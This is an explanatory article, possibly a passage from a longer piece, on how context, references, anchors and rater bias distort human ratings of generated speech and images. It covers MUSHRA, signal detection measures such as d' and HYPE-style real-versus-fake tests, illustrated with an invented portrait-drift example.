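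Pavlovic and colleagues then repeated the experiment with natural speech in every test, without telling listeners that it was a reference. The eight systems' ratings in the separate tests correlated with their ratings in the joint test at 0.48 without natural speech and 0.99 with it, consistent with the range-frequency model. But adding natural speech did not make the ratings less dependent on the other systems when listeners used a different scale, on which they could choose any number in proportion to the quality they heard.

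### Older systems beside newer ones

New samples can also extend the range upwards. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate older synthesizers from the Blizzard Challenge 2013, a speech synthesis competition, alongside four modern ones. The older synthesizers scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the three older synthesizers kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared, another example of compression.

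Le Maguer and colleagues conclude that a mean opinion score should generally not be treated as an absolute value. They followed this up in 2024 with *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation*. The ADAPT research centre's announcement, *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, describes four experiments that replicated and extended the 2013 competition and showed that scores change when better or worse systems are included in the test.

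The portrait team could therefore find drift where there was none. If it added an excellent new generator to this year's test, the scores of A and B would probably fall even if their portraits were as natural as before. In the invented example, adding the photograph to last year's test lowered the mean for unchanged portraits from 3.25 to 2.91.

Published scores for the speech synthesizer Tacotron 2 may reflect this effect. Cooper and Yamagishi list three of them:

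| Year | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.53 |
| 2020 | 4.20 |
| 2022 | 3.01 |

They joke that Tacotron 2 seems to have become less natural over the years. They suggest that researchers may have unintentionally narrowed the range of quality in their tests by comparing it with better and better competitors. They warn that it is "not at all valid" to compare the three scores directly, because the tests differed in their listeners, sentences, training data, software and even the steps on the scale. Experiments by Chiang and colleagues showed that differences in listeners alone can change scores a lot. The fall of 1.52 points is therefore compatible with range-equalising bias but doesn't measure its size.

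The labels on the scale don't solve the problem either. Zieliński's later review, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* (2016), advises researchers not to draw conclusions about quality from the label nearest to a score. An average of 3.9 on the standard scale doesn't mean people consider the portraits good. The other samples might have less effect on a label such as "could pass for an unedited phone photograph", because it refers to something outside the test, but these experiments on speech used more general labels, so they can't confirm this.

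### Narrow and wide ranges

Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers who want to separate similar systems to keep the range of quality in the test fairly small, but the worst system may then get a low score even if it is quite good. They describe a pairwise comparison as an extreme case of zooming in on a narrow range. Narrowing the range thus makes a rating study more like a pairwise comparison, because it separates systems more finely but ties their scores less closely to any outside standard.

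A wide range of quality among the samples, however, makes small differences harder to detect. The photograph reveals the portraits' shared loss, but it also narrows the gap between this year's portraits 2 and 3, from 1.00 point when raters see only the five portraits to 0.59 when they see the photograph too. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the team would need nearly three times as many to tell the two portraits apart, if the raters' random error stayed the same.

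Recent work on speech codecs, which compress speech for transmission, suggests that the trade-off is less consistent in practice. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners score one codec at a time beside a clean recording and a deliberately degraded one. When they narrowed the range by replacing the degraded recording with a better one, the codecs' scores fell. The differences among three of the four codecs became clearer, but the top two became harder to separate. Two codecs also changed places in the ranking, which the researchers could not explain. Ordinary absolute ratings of the same codecs could not separate those next to each other in the ranking, apparently because of a ceiling effect.

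The team should therefore choose the range to suit the decision. To help B's developer choose between two candidate versions, it can show raters only portraits from those versions. To look for shared drift, it needs to include photographs or last year's portraits in the test and collect more ratings to make up for the compression. It should keep the mix constant, because rank depends on how many samples of each kind the raters see. If last year's raters saw 20 photographs among 200 portraits, this year's raters should too.

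### Evidence on images and video

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how the other samples in a test change the scores of generated images or video, the way Cooper and Yamagishi did for speech. Some researchers do suspect an effect. *Image Intrinsic Scale Assessment* (2025) tests an assumption about how the perceived quality of an image changes as the image shrinks. Ratings of 378 out of 420 images fitted the assumption. The paper suggests several possible reasons why the others did not, including anchoring by the other images in the session, but does not test them.

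Older evidence makes it likely that the other samples in a test also affect how people rate images. The ITU's warning about the range of quality in a test concerns television pictures. Zieliński cites a 1982 experiment in which the spacing of the other samples shifted people's judgements of how dark something looked by up to 25%. Having seen many real photographs may not keep raters' standards steady, since listeners have heard even more human speech and their scores still moved by a point.

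Audio researchers still have listeners rate the same samples in different tests, which is the design needed to measure how the other samples change the scores. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict listeners' ratings, in which one track used 400 speech samples at three sampling rates. The sampling rate determines how much high-frequency detail a recording can hold. Listeners rated each sampling rate in a separate test, and then all the samples together. *HighRateMOS* (2025), which presents a model for predicting such scores, reports that listeners rated naturalness from 1 to 5. The competitors had to predict the mixed ratings from the separate ones. They made their largest errors at the lowest sampling rate, perhaps because listeners judged those samples differently after hearing more detailed ones. Huang and colleagues report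 how accurate the predictions were, but not how much the scores changed between the tests.

The team could test this on a small scale with its own portraits. One group of raters would see only last year's stored portraits, another only this year's, and a third both sets mixed. Suppose the third group rates this year's portraits 1.0 point lower on average than last year's, while the means of the first two groups differ by 0.3. Separate yearly tests would then have hidden about 70% of the difference that raters see when they view both sets.

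## Adding real samples and degraded samples as fixed points

In the five-portrait example, the photograph revealed the shared loss because its naturalness did not change between the two tests. Audio and video engineers have built several test formats around such fixed points. Raters know which sample is the reference in some formats but not in others. The most elaborate format, MUSHRA, also fixes the lower part of the scale with a low anchor, a deliberately degraded sample.

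### How the formats work

The simplest format is an ordinary absolute rating test with a few references mixed in. Raters grade a photograph like any other picture, without knowing that it is real, and the analyst subtracts afterwards. ITU includes this format among its video methods, and the video-software company Fora Soft gives the usual difference score:

D = grade for the sample − grade for the reference + 5

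If a rater gives a portrait a 3 and the photograph a 4, D is 4. A D of 5 means the sample is as good as the reference. If the portrait gets a 5 and the photograph a 4, D is 6, so D can also show that a rater graded a generated sample above a real one. Since a portrait has no original, the team would subtract the rater's average grade for all the photographs.

In degradation category rating, the rater sees a labelled reference and then grades the damage in a sample. This works well for small losses, but Fora Soft points out that the top grade is "imperceptible", so the scale has no grade for a sample that looks better than its reference. A portrait also couldn't get the top grade if the reference were a photograph of someone else, because the difference would be visible.

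A comparison mean opinion score, or CMOS, is the average grade that raters give one sample relative to another on a scale from −3 to +3. If the other sample is always a human recording, 0 means "as good as the human recording". Because human recordings do not drift, this format can reveal shared drift. ITU (2003) warns that comparison grades are generally not equivalent to differences between separate ratings.

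MUSHRA is short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) defines the procedure:

1. The listener hears the original recording, labelled as the reference.
2. The same page offers a set of unlabelled versions. They include the output of each system under test, a second copy of the original (the hidden reference), a low anchor without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz, and a mid-quality anchor without those above 7 kHz. ITU recommends at most 12 versions.
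3. The listener switches freely between them and sets a slider for each from 0 to 100. Five equal bands run from "bad" to "excellent".
4. The instructions require at least one score of 100, since one of the versions is the original.
5. The analyst excludes anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or the mid-quality anchor above 90 on more than 15%.

These rules make sense for a codec, whose best possible output is the unchanged recording, but a speech synthesizer can read a sentence differently from the reference without reading it worse. The ITU also intends MUSHRA for systems that clearly degrade the audio, and warns that the results may be invalid if most scores lie between 80 and 100.

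### What subtraction removes

Suppose that rater i gives sample j the score

x_ij = a_i + b_i × q_j

where q_j is the sample's latent quality, a_i is the rater's leniency and b_i is how far the rater stretches the scale. Subtracting the rater's score for the reference, R, gives

x_ij − x_iR = b_i × (q_j − q_R)

The leniency cancels, but the stretch remains. To remove the stretch too, the analyst needs another fixed point, such as a low anchor, L:

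(x_ij − x_iL) / (x_iR − x_iL) = (q_j − q_L) / (q_R − q_L)

The table applies this to one of this year's portraits, which is at −1.6 on the naturalness line. The photograph is at 0, and the low anchor, a heavily smoothed photograph, is at −4.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 (stricter) | Rater 3 (wider scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Portrait | 74 | 64 | 58 |
| Smoothed photograph | 50 | 40 | 10 |
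| Portrait minus photograph | −16 | −16 | −32 |
| Portrait, rescaled to 0–100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Differences in stretch matter if the team recruits new raters each year. If last year's raters all scored like rater 3 and this year's like rater 1, the rated gap between portraits and photographs would only double, from 8 points to 16, although the true gap has quadrupled, from 0.4 to 1.6. After rescaling, the rated gap also quadruples, from 10 to 40.

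Scores also contain random error. If the errors are independent and equally large, subtracting the score for a single photograph doubles the error variance, so it is better to subtract an average over several photographs. Subtraction also doesn't fully remove differences in leniency at the top of a scale. Suppose the scale ends at 5, and a strict rater gives the photograph a 4 and the portrait a 2, a gap of 2. A rater two points more lenient would give them a 6 and a 4, but the photograph can only get a 5, so the gap shrinks to 1.

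Experts disagree about rescaling. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) recommends it for combining tests that share a reference and an anchor, with the reference set to 100 and the anchor to its average over the tests. The ITU says that researchers should not use additional anchors to rescale results between tests. The rescaling formula makes the strong assumption that each rater's scale is linear between the fixed points.

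Some of Lechler and colleagues' results suggest caution, because a shared reference and anchor did not make different groups of listeners use the scale in the same way. They gave the same MUSHRA test to in-house experts and to paid listeners on Prolific and MTurk. All the groups ranked the codecs in the same order. Prolific listeners' scores were close to the experts', but MTurk listeners' scores were further off, particularly for codecs in the middle of the range.

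### What a low anchor adds

The range-frequency model shows how a low anchor would affect the five portraits, with the same weights and the same loss as before.

| Fixed points in the test | Mean of the portraits last year | Mean now | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |
| Photograph | 2.91 | 2.28 | 0.63 |
| Photograph and anchor at −3 | 3.73 | 2.93 | 0.80 |
| Photograph and anchor at −6 | 3.87 | 3.47 | 0.40 |

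With an anchor at −3, the worst portrait is no longer at the bottom of the range, so its grade now falls as well, from 2.73 to 1.93. But an anchor at −6 is so bad that all the portraits' grades bunch together near the top, and the drop is smaller than with no anchor. Lechler and Balić similarly recommend, based on their codec tests, a reference and an anchor that closely bound the expected range of quality.

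### Human speech as the reference

*Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the format suits modern speech synthesizers, using 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil. Each listener rated 100 sentences in five versions: three synthesizers (FastSpeech2, VITS and StyleTTS2), the human recording and a low anchor.

About 100 people per language took the standard test. A similar number took a version without the labelled reference, in which the human recording was one of the unlabelled samples. Groups of 20 used detailed score sheets, with or without a labelled reference. In another test, 15 listeners per language compared each synthesizer directly with the human recording on a scale from −3 to +3, without knowing which was which.

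| Language and test | Anchor | FastSpeech2 | VITS | StyleTTS2 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil, standard MUSHRA | 20.1 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Tamil, no labelled reference | 21.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Tamil, score sheets | 45.0 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| Tamil, score sheets, no labelled reference | 54.7 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 91.1 | 96.0 |
| Tamil, direct comparison with human | | −0.60 | −0.57 | +0.24 | |
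| Hindi, standard MUSHRA | 70.8 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 84.2 |
| Hindi, no labelled reference | 71.8 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 68.1 | 76.4 |
| Hindi, score sheets | 80.7 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 90.9 |
| Hindi, score sheets, no labelled reference | 88.5 | 81.5 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 88.6 |
| Hindi, direct comparison with human | | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.11 | |

In Tamil, StyleTTS2 scored 14 points below the human recording in the standard MUSHRA test. In direct comparison, listeners slightly preferred it to the recording, by 0.24 with a margin of error of 0.09. They chose StyleTTS2 in 54% of comparisons and the recording in 41%, and rated the rest equal. Removing the label from the reference narrowed the MUSHRA gap to 2 points.

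A smaller test in English, with 30 listeners, gave a similar result. Under MUSHRA, StyleTTS2 scored 73.3 and the human scored 82.6, but StyleTTS2 scored 0.21 higher in the direct comparison. When listeners used score sheets and had no labelled reference, StyleTTS2 scored 78.5 and the human scored 79.6.

Hiding the label changed the human recording's score at least as much as the synthesizers' scores. In Tamil, the human recording's score fell by 6.5 points and StyleTTS2's rose by 5.3. In Hindi, the human recording's score fell by 7.8 points, while no synthesizer's rose by more than 1.4. Part of the original gap may therefore come from listeners who recognised the reference among the unlabelled samples and rated it highly because the instructions described it as high quality.

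MUSHRA's rule for excluding raters can widen the gap further. When Varadhan and colleagues excluded more of the listeners who had given the human recording low scores, the ranking stayed the same, but the synthesizers' scores fell and the human recording's rose. Some of those listeners may have been careless, but others may have preferred a synthesizer. Excluding them partly builds the human recording's superiority into the data.

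### A penalty for difference or a reward for pleasantness

Varadhan and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two tests to "reference-matching bias". A sentence can be read aloud well in several ways, but listeners with a labelled reference mark down any reading that differs from it. In a survey after the test, 55% of 89 listeners said they preferred one of two samples because it was closer to the reference.

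The researchers also point to the Hindi anchor, a human recording without its high frequencies. It kept the reference's intonation exactly and outscored all three synthesizers. But it also outscored them when the reference was unlabeled, with 71.8 against 68.8 for the best synthesizer. Listeners may have cared more about human delivery than about a full range of frequencies.

The conflict could also arise because listeners favor pleasantness in direct comparisons. They judged which sample was better, which need not be the more human one, although Varadhan and colleagues treat direct comparison as the gold standard. No synthesizer can resemble human speech more closely than human speech does, so a preference for StyleTTS2 over the human must partly reflect something else, such as a clearer voice or a livelier reading. The human recordings may also have been unexciting, since only 42% of listeners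 in the survey rated examples of them as excellent.

Both effects are probably present. Removing the label closed about 85% of the gap between the human recording and the best synthesizer in Tamil, and slightly more than half of it in Hindi. This supports the idea that listeners penalize samples for departing from a labelled reference. But the human recording stayed ahead in both languages, and its 7.6-point lead in Hindi is hard to reconcile with a near tie in direct comparison. The two formats also differed in their listeners, the number of samples on a page and the presence of an anchor, so the label can't explain everything.

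Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by having a second person record every sentence and hiding those recordings among the samples. If listeners scored the second speaker well below the labelled reference, they would be penalising any difference from the reference, because both recordings are real. The same test would work with photographs of two people at the same bus stop.

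In a study of drift, it does less harm if raters penalize portraits for differing from the labelled photograph than if they reward pleasantness. Suppose raters take 10 points off every portrait for not matching the photograph. Portraits lose those points in both years, so the measured change between the years is still correct. But if raters reward gloss, the reward grows as portraits become glossier and offsets the loss the team wants to find. The team can reduce both problems by leaving the photographs unlabelled and asking whether the skin looks natural instead of which picture is better.

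### Anchors with the right fault

The Hindi anchor failed as a low fixed point because it scored higher than the three synthesizers it was supposed to score below. Rescaling the ratings to set this anchor at 0 would give all three synthesizers negative scores. For the Tamil test, Varadhan and colleagues built a different anchor by damaging StyleTTS2's output. They flattened the pitch, slowed the speech, added mispronunciations, and skipped or repeated words in some samples. The Tamil anchor scored 20.1.

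Rescaling works with this anchor. In the standard Tamil test, StyleTTS2 lies 79% of the way from the anchor to the human recording, and this rises to 96% without a labelled reference. With score sheets, it lies 88% of the way whether or not the reference is labelled. The sheets seem to have made Tamil listeners less sensitive to the label, but the raw Hindi scores show no such effect, since removing the label still shrank the gap from 15.3 points to 2.9.

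Varadhan and colleagues conclude that a very poor anchor doesn't affect the other scores and that researchers might do without anchors. Their data can't establish this because they used one anchor in Hindi and the other in Tamil, so the effect of the anchor can't be separated from the effect of the language. Testing the claim would require groups that hear the same sentences in the same language, some with the anchor and some without.

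The ITU recommends anchors whose faults resemble those of the systems under test. Lechler and colleagues found in a pilot that listeners had trouble judging codecs beside a recording with its high frequencies removed, because the codecs had a different kind of fault. The researchers switched to a low-quality codec as the anchor. Similarly, for waxy portraits, a photograph with smoothed skin and strengthened colours would be a better anchor than a blurred one, and the team can apply the same edits every year.

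Such an anchor also helps to screen raters. The team could exclude people who often rate the smoothed copy as more natural than its original. Lechler and colleagues use a similar rule, disqualifying listeners who score the anchor above the hidden reference too often. Unlike MUSHRA's cut-off of 90, the team's rule wouldn't exclude a rater merely for finding a generated portrait more natural than a photograph.

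### Score sheets

The detailed score sheets address a different problem, that listeners who give a single score may weigh its parts differently. Varadhan and colleagues had them rate liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100, and count specific faults. The score is the average of the three ratings minus a penalty for each fault:

- 5 points for a mild mispronunciation, an unnatural pause or change of speed, a digital artifact or a sudden change in energy
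- 10 points for a severe mispronunciation
- 25 points for a skipped word.

For example, a voice with ratings of 85, 85 and 100 averages 90. One digital artifact and one mild mispronunciation lower the score to 80. Listeners could revise their answers if the result seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3% of cases.

The sheets reduced the standard deviation of the scores by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. A smaller spread helps only if the differences between systems don't shrink as much. In Tamil, the gap between StyleTTS2 and FastSpeech2 stayed at about 6.4 points, so each rating became more informative. The sheets also showed that VITS had nearly twice as many sudden changes in energy as StyleTTS2 in Hindi, although their overall scores were close. Listeners took nearly twice as long with the sheets.

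The weights determine how much drift in one property changes the total. The guidelines suggest a liveliness rating of 70 for a monotonous voice and 100 for a human-like one, so a voice that becomes completely flat would lose only 10 points overall, less than half the penalty for one skipped word. If its developer also eliminated two mild mispronunciations per sentence, the total would not change. Whatever formula produces the total, the team should separately report the rating for the property it cares about.

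### Scores that move between fixed points

A good reference and a good anchor fix only the ends of the scale. In Zieliński's experiment, the score of the 7 kHz anchor that ITU prescribes shifted by 27.3 points depending on the mix of samples. The scores of the original and the 3.5 kHz anchor hardly changed, and the shift was largest in the middle of the scale. Rescaling the scores to align the two ends could not have removed the shift, because the ends already nearly matched.

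The listeners in that experiment were inexperienced, but experienced listeners are affected too. Zieliński describes a 2007 experiment with colleagues in which the mix of samples shifted experienced listeners' MUSHRA scores by up to 22% of the scale, and the range of quality shifted them by up to 13%. Showing one slider at a time instead of many didn't help either. *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (Balyka and Zielinski, 2025) compared scales with and without labels in tests with more than 120 listeners, and found that the mix of samples distorts the scale more than the labels do.

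Shared drift alone changes the mix of portraits that raters see. Last year most portraits were close to the photographs, and this year most are in the middle of the range. Raters who tend to spread their scores evenly will score some of this year's portraits higher as a result, which hides part of the loss. In the table with the anchor at −3, the mean falls by 0.80, but it would fall by 1.60 if raters considered only distances.

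One possible remedy is to rate each generator in the same context, as Lechler and Balić did by testing one codec at a time. Their results differed from standard MUSHRA by at most 3.4 points in the first experiment and 0.5 points in the second. IETF (2026), a draft on codec testing from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes this format as more stable than absolute rating, because the reference and anchor fix the expected range, but slightly less sensitive than standard MUSHRA to very small differences. Raters don't see other generators on the same page, but they may still remember earlier pages.

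The team could also include photographs with several known amounts of smoothing. Last year's portraits might have scored about the same as photographs with 10% smoothing, and this year's about the same as those with 40%. That comparison holds even if raters now use parts of the scale differently, because samples of equal quality in the same test should still get about equal scores. But artificial smoothing has to look enough like the generators' waxiness, which a small pilot could check.

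### Choosing the photographs

Choosing a reference is harder for images than for codecs because many different pictures can satisfy the same prompt. Zieliński's criteria were that a recording should expose the fault under study, be consistent throughout and represent what people really hear. The ITU adds that the content should not be so attractive or disagreeable that it distracts listeners from the damage. These rules are for audio, so applying them to photographs takes some judgement.

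The real photographs and the generated portraits should show similar subjects. If the photographs show elderly men and the portraits show young women, raters may find the portraits smoother because of the subjects rather than the generators. The team can start with real phone snapshots, write a caption for each and use the captions as prompts. The two sets will then match overall in age, setting, distance and lighting, although no portrait will match its photograph exactly. Several photographs per type of scene are better than one, because no single photograph is the correct answer. If the team shows labelled examples, they should be varied, so that raters learn what phone snapshots look like instead of matching one face.

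The camera style should match the target too. Studio portraits with make-up and retouching would make waxy skin seem normal. Phones can smooth faces automatically, so the team should record which phones and settings the photographers used, and leave out pictures with beauty filters. The team also needs to know where each picture came from, since a supposed photograph from the web may be generated.

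Differences in resolution and compression can reveal which picture is the reference. A 12-megapixel photograph will look sharper than a 1-megapixel portrait even if the portrait's skin is perfect. In a similar study of sound, Lechler and Balić used a reference with a higher sampling rate than the codecs, and they suspect that this contrast made the best codecs harder to tell apart. The team should bring all the pictures to the same size, crop and file format, and save them with the same compression settings. The final size must still be large enough to show pores, or the processing will hide the quality loss being studied.

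Finally, the team should draw the photographs at random from all suitable snapshots, with a rule written in advance for rejecting unusable ones, such as those with the face out of focus. HPSv3 selected photographs for beauty in its preference dataset, but attractive photographs may already have the soft light and strong colours of the drifted portraits. The team should choose the generated portraits the same way, because comparing a random photograph with the best of 20 portraits would make the generator look better than it is.

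## Asking whether a sample is real or generated

Photographs and anchors make a rating test steadier, but raters still have to turn what they see into a grade. The team could instead mix A's portraits with phone snapshots and ask people which ones are real. This question has a correct answer, and chance accuracy gives its results a natural zero. If people do no better than chance, those people can't perceive any difference between A's portraits and photographs under those conditions.

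Accuracy figures are specific to the test conditions, because the same people might do better with larger pictures or more time. Accuracy also depends heavily on who is looking and at which images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 62%, while *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports about 85%.

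*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) defines photorealism by how badly people do at telling generated images from real ones. It uses this definition to avoid questions such as "Is the image photorealistic?", which ask for an opinion. Because the task has correct answers, researchers can also pay raters for accuracy. The task is also better than a preference vote at separating how natural an image looks from how much raters like it.

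### One sample or two

Psychologists call the single-sample version, in which raters judge one picture at a time, a yes/no task. The paired version, in which raters pick the real picture out of a pair, is called two-alternative forced choice. Papers on generators often mix up the two terms. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, use "two alternative forced choice" for a task with one image and two possible answers. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check whether raters saw one picture or a pair.

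The two versions are open to different biases, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls criterion bias and position bias. A rater who sees single pictures may tend to answer "generated" when in doubt. This habit has no effect with pairs, because exactly one picture is real, but the rater may favour the picture on the left. Putting the photograph on a random side keeps this preference from helping or hurting any generator.

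### The formulas

Signal detection theory separates a rater's ability to tell two kinds of sample apart from any habit of giving one answer. For a single-sample test it needs two proportions. H, the hit rate, is the share of generated samples that the rater calls generated. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of real samples that the rater calls generated. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

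d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z is the inverse of Φ. It turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The first measure, discriminability (d'), is the distance between the average real sample and the average generated sample as raters perceive them, in units of perceptual noise. This noise includes raters' errors and variation among samples, since some photographs look less natural than others. Photographs lie at 0 on the naturalness line, so if the line uses the same units, a generator at −1.6 has a d' of 1.6.

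The response criterion, c, measures how far the rater's cut-off lies from the midpoint between the two averages. A rater with a c of 0 favours neither answer, one with a negative c favours "generated", and one with a positive c favours "real".

A paired test is a comparison, so Thurstone's formula applies, with the photograph as one of the contestants:

proportion correct = Φ(d' / √2)

d' = √2 × z(proportion correct)

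The people tested by Kamali and colleagues correctly identified an average of 76% of generated images and 74% of real ones. H is therefore 0.76 and F is 0.26, which gives

d' = z(0.76) − z(0.26) = 0.706 + 0.643 = 1.35

The criterion is −0.03, so on average these people hardly favoured either answer. From more than 3,000 generated images, the researchers had chosen ones that were not obviously generated at first glance, and a random selection would probably have given a higher d'.

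Overall accuracy was 75%, which gives a d' of 1.35. A reader misled by the term "forced choice" might use the formula for pairs and get 0.95 instead. With a d' of 1.35, people should pick the photograph out of a pair about 83% of the time. Accuracies from single-sample and paired tests are therefore comparable only after conversion to d'.

### When the error rate changes and d' does not

Many studies report only an error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose three raters are equally good at telling this year's generated portraits from real ones, with a d' of 1.6, but place their cut-offs differently.

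| | Balanced rater | Suspicious rater | Trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "generated" below | −0.8 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Generated portraits called generated | 78.8% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| Photographs called generated | 21.2% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Error rate | 21.2% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| c | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| d' | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The error rate varies by 6.5 percentage points, and the share of portraits caught varies by far more, although all three see the same difference.

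A shift in rater bias could hide a real loss. Suppose d' was 1.2 last year and the raters were balanced, giving an error rate of 27.4%. This year d' is 1.6, but the raters have read a lot about fake pictures and become suspicious, so the error rate is 27.7%. A team that looked only at error rates would conclude nothing had changed.

Biases this large do occur. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of generated portraits, compared with 84.7% for people. But the model also labeled 68.2% of real photographs as generated, compared with 14.3% for people. These rates give a d' of 1.30 for the model and 2.09 for people.

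The opposite bias, toward answering "real", can make people seem worse at spotting generated images than they are. One group in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) recognised only 39.6% of the generated images, which looks worse than guessing, but they also called only 20.6% of the real images generated. Their d' was about 0.56, so they could perceive some difference even though they answered "real" most of the time.

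The criterion also helps to interpret a change in accuracy. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a training session with 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. After the session, the analysts' d' rose by 0.36, while c moved by −0.12, a shift that was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better perception rather than from a habit of saying "generated" more often, which the imbalance in the training images might have taught.

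### Calculating d' safely

Averaging different raters' answers before calculating d' usually makes d' too small. If the team pooled the suspicious rater's answers with the trusting rater's, H would be 72.3% and F would be 27.7%. The pooled d' would be 1.18, although each rater's own d' is 1.6. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling answers only from people with similar ability and bias. It is safer to calculate d' for each rater and then average the results. The d' values calculated here from published averages are probably somewhat low for the same reason.

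If a rater catches every generated portrait, d' has no finite value, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of samples of each kind. A rater who catches all 50 portraits and mistakes 5 of 50 photographs for generated images then has an H of 50.5/51, an F of 5.5/51 and a d' of 3.57. This value depends a good deal on the correction, so if many raters score perfectly, the team needs harder material or more samples.

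The formula for single samples also assumes that perceptions of real and generated samples follow normal distributions with the same spread. This may not hold under drift: if training has made A's portraits very alike, raters' impressions of them could vary less than their impressions of photographs, and d' would then depend partly on the cut-off. Plain "real" or "generated" answers can't reveal this, but confidence ratings on, say, six steps from "definitely real" to "definitely generated" can, because each boundary between steps gives another cut-off with its own H and F. Plotting H against F gives a curve, and the area under it estimates how often the rater would be right with pairs.

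### HYPE

Researchers had asked people to spot generated images before 2019, but each group used its own method. *HYPE* introduced a standard test with two versions.

The timed version is designed to find how long a rater must see an image to judge correctly, about 75% of the time, whether it is real. After a countdown, a face appears, at first for half a second, followed by four distorted images that keep it from lingering in the rater's vision. The rater answers "real" or "fake" and learns whether the answer was correct. Consistently correct answers shorten the next exposures and mistakes lengthen them, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. For a balanced rater, 75% accuracy means a d' of 1.35, so this version holds discriminability constant and varies the exposure time. Each rater completes three blocks of 150 images, and the score is the most frequent exposure time in each block,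 averaged over the three.

The untimed version shows 50 real and 50 generated images for as long as the rater likes. The score is the error rate, counting both fakes judged real and real images judged fake. Raters know that half the images are real, which discourages them from leaning towards one answer. Thirty raters cost about $60 and took 10 minutes each, compared with $360 and an hour each for the timed version. In both versions, raters first had to pass a qualifying test by correctly classifying at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fake ones, so the scores describe people with some skill at the task.

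The main demonstration used StyleGAN, a face generator, with and without the truncation trick. The trick keeps the generator's random inputs close to their average, which produces more typical faces and less variety.

| StyleGAN faces, 1,024 pixels wide | With truncation | Without truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time needed | 363 ms | 241 ms |
| Fakes taken for real | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Real faces taken for fake | 26.8% | 19.5% |
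| Overall error rate | 27.6% | 19.0% |
| d' from these averages | 1.19 | 1.76 |

Both versions of the test favoured truncation, and raters showed little bias, so the error rate and d' agree.

Raters judging a StyleGAN trained on celebrity faces only 64 pixels wide had an overall error rate of 50.7%, but they took 62.2% of the fakes for real. They also accepted 60.7% of the real faces, so the 62.2% reflects a tendency to answer "real". The d' was −0.04, which means that raters could not tell the real and fake faces apart. They performed at chance under particular conditions, since a 64-pixel face has no visible pores for a generator to get wrong.

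On the same small faces, the untimed version separated the two worst generators, with error rates of 10.0% and 3.8%, but the timed version did not, because raters recognised both sets of fakes at the minimum exposure. A time limit also seems a poor choice for the portrait team, since raters may need longer to notice smooth skin.

### A larger test and a disagreement with automated metrics

Stein and colleagues based a much larger study on the untimed version. They tested 41 generators and collected more than 207,000 answers from 1,036 people. The generators covered four sets of images: small pictures of objects and animals, larger pictures from the ImageNet collection, faces, and bedrooms. At least 25 people judged each generator. Each person saw images from only one generator, mixed with real images from its training set, and did 40 practice trials followed by 200 test trials. The software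 showed them the correct answer after every trial.

The researchers wanted to know whether automated metrics agree with people. The best-known metric, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), passes real and generated images through a neural network trained to recognise objects, then measures how much the two sets of outputs differ in their averages and variation. A lower FID is supposed to mean a better generator. The five generators shown here are from the eleven ImageNet generators, with d' calculated from the average error rates. GANs are an older type of generator, trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones, and diffusion models build an image by gradually removing noise.

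| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% | 1.13 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% | 2.04 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% | 1.60 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% | 1.00 |
| DiT-XL-2, stronger guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% | 0.88 |

StyleGAN-XL has a better FID than LDM, but people mistook LDM's images for real ones about twice as often. Diffusion models were the most convincing type on three of the four sets, yet they tended to rank lower by FID than by people's answers. GANs and diffusion models did about equally well on faces. Stein and colleagues attribute the mismatch between FID and people's answers to the network that FID relies on, and they found better agreement when they replaced it with the newer DINOv2.

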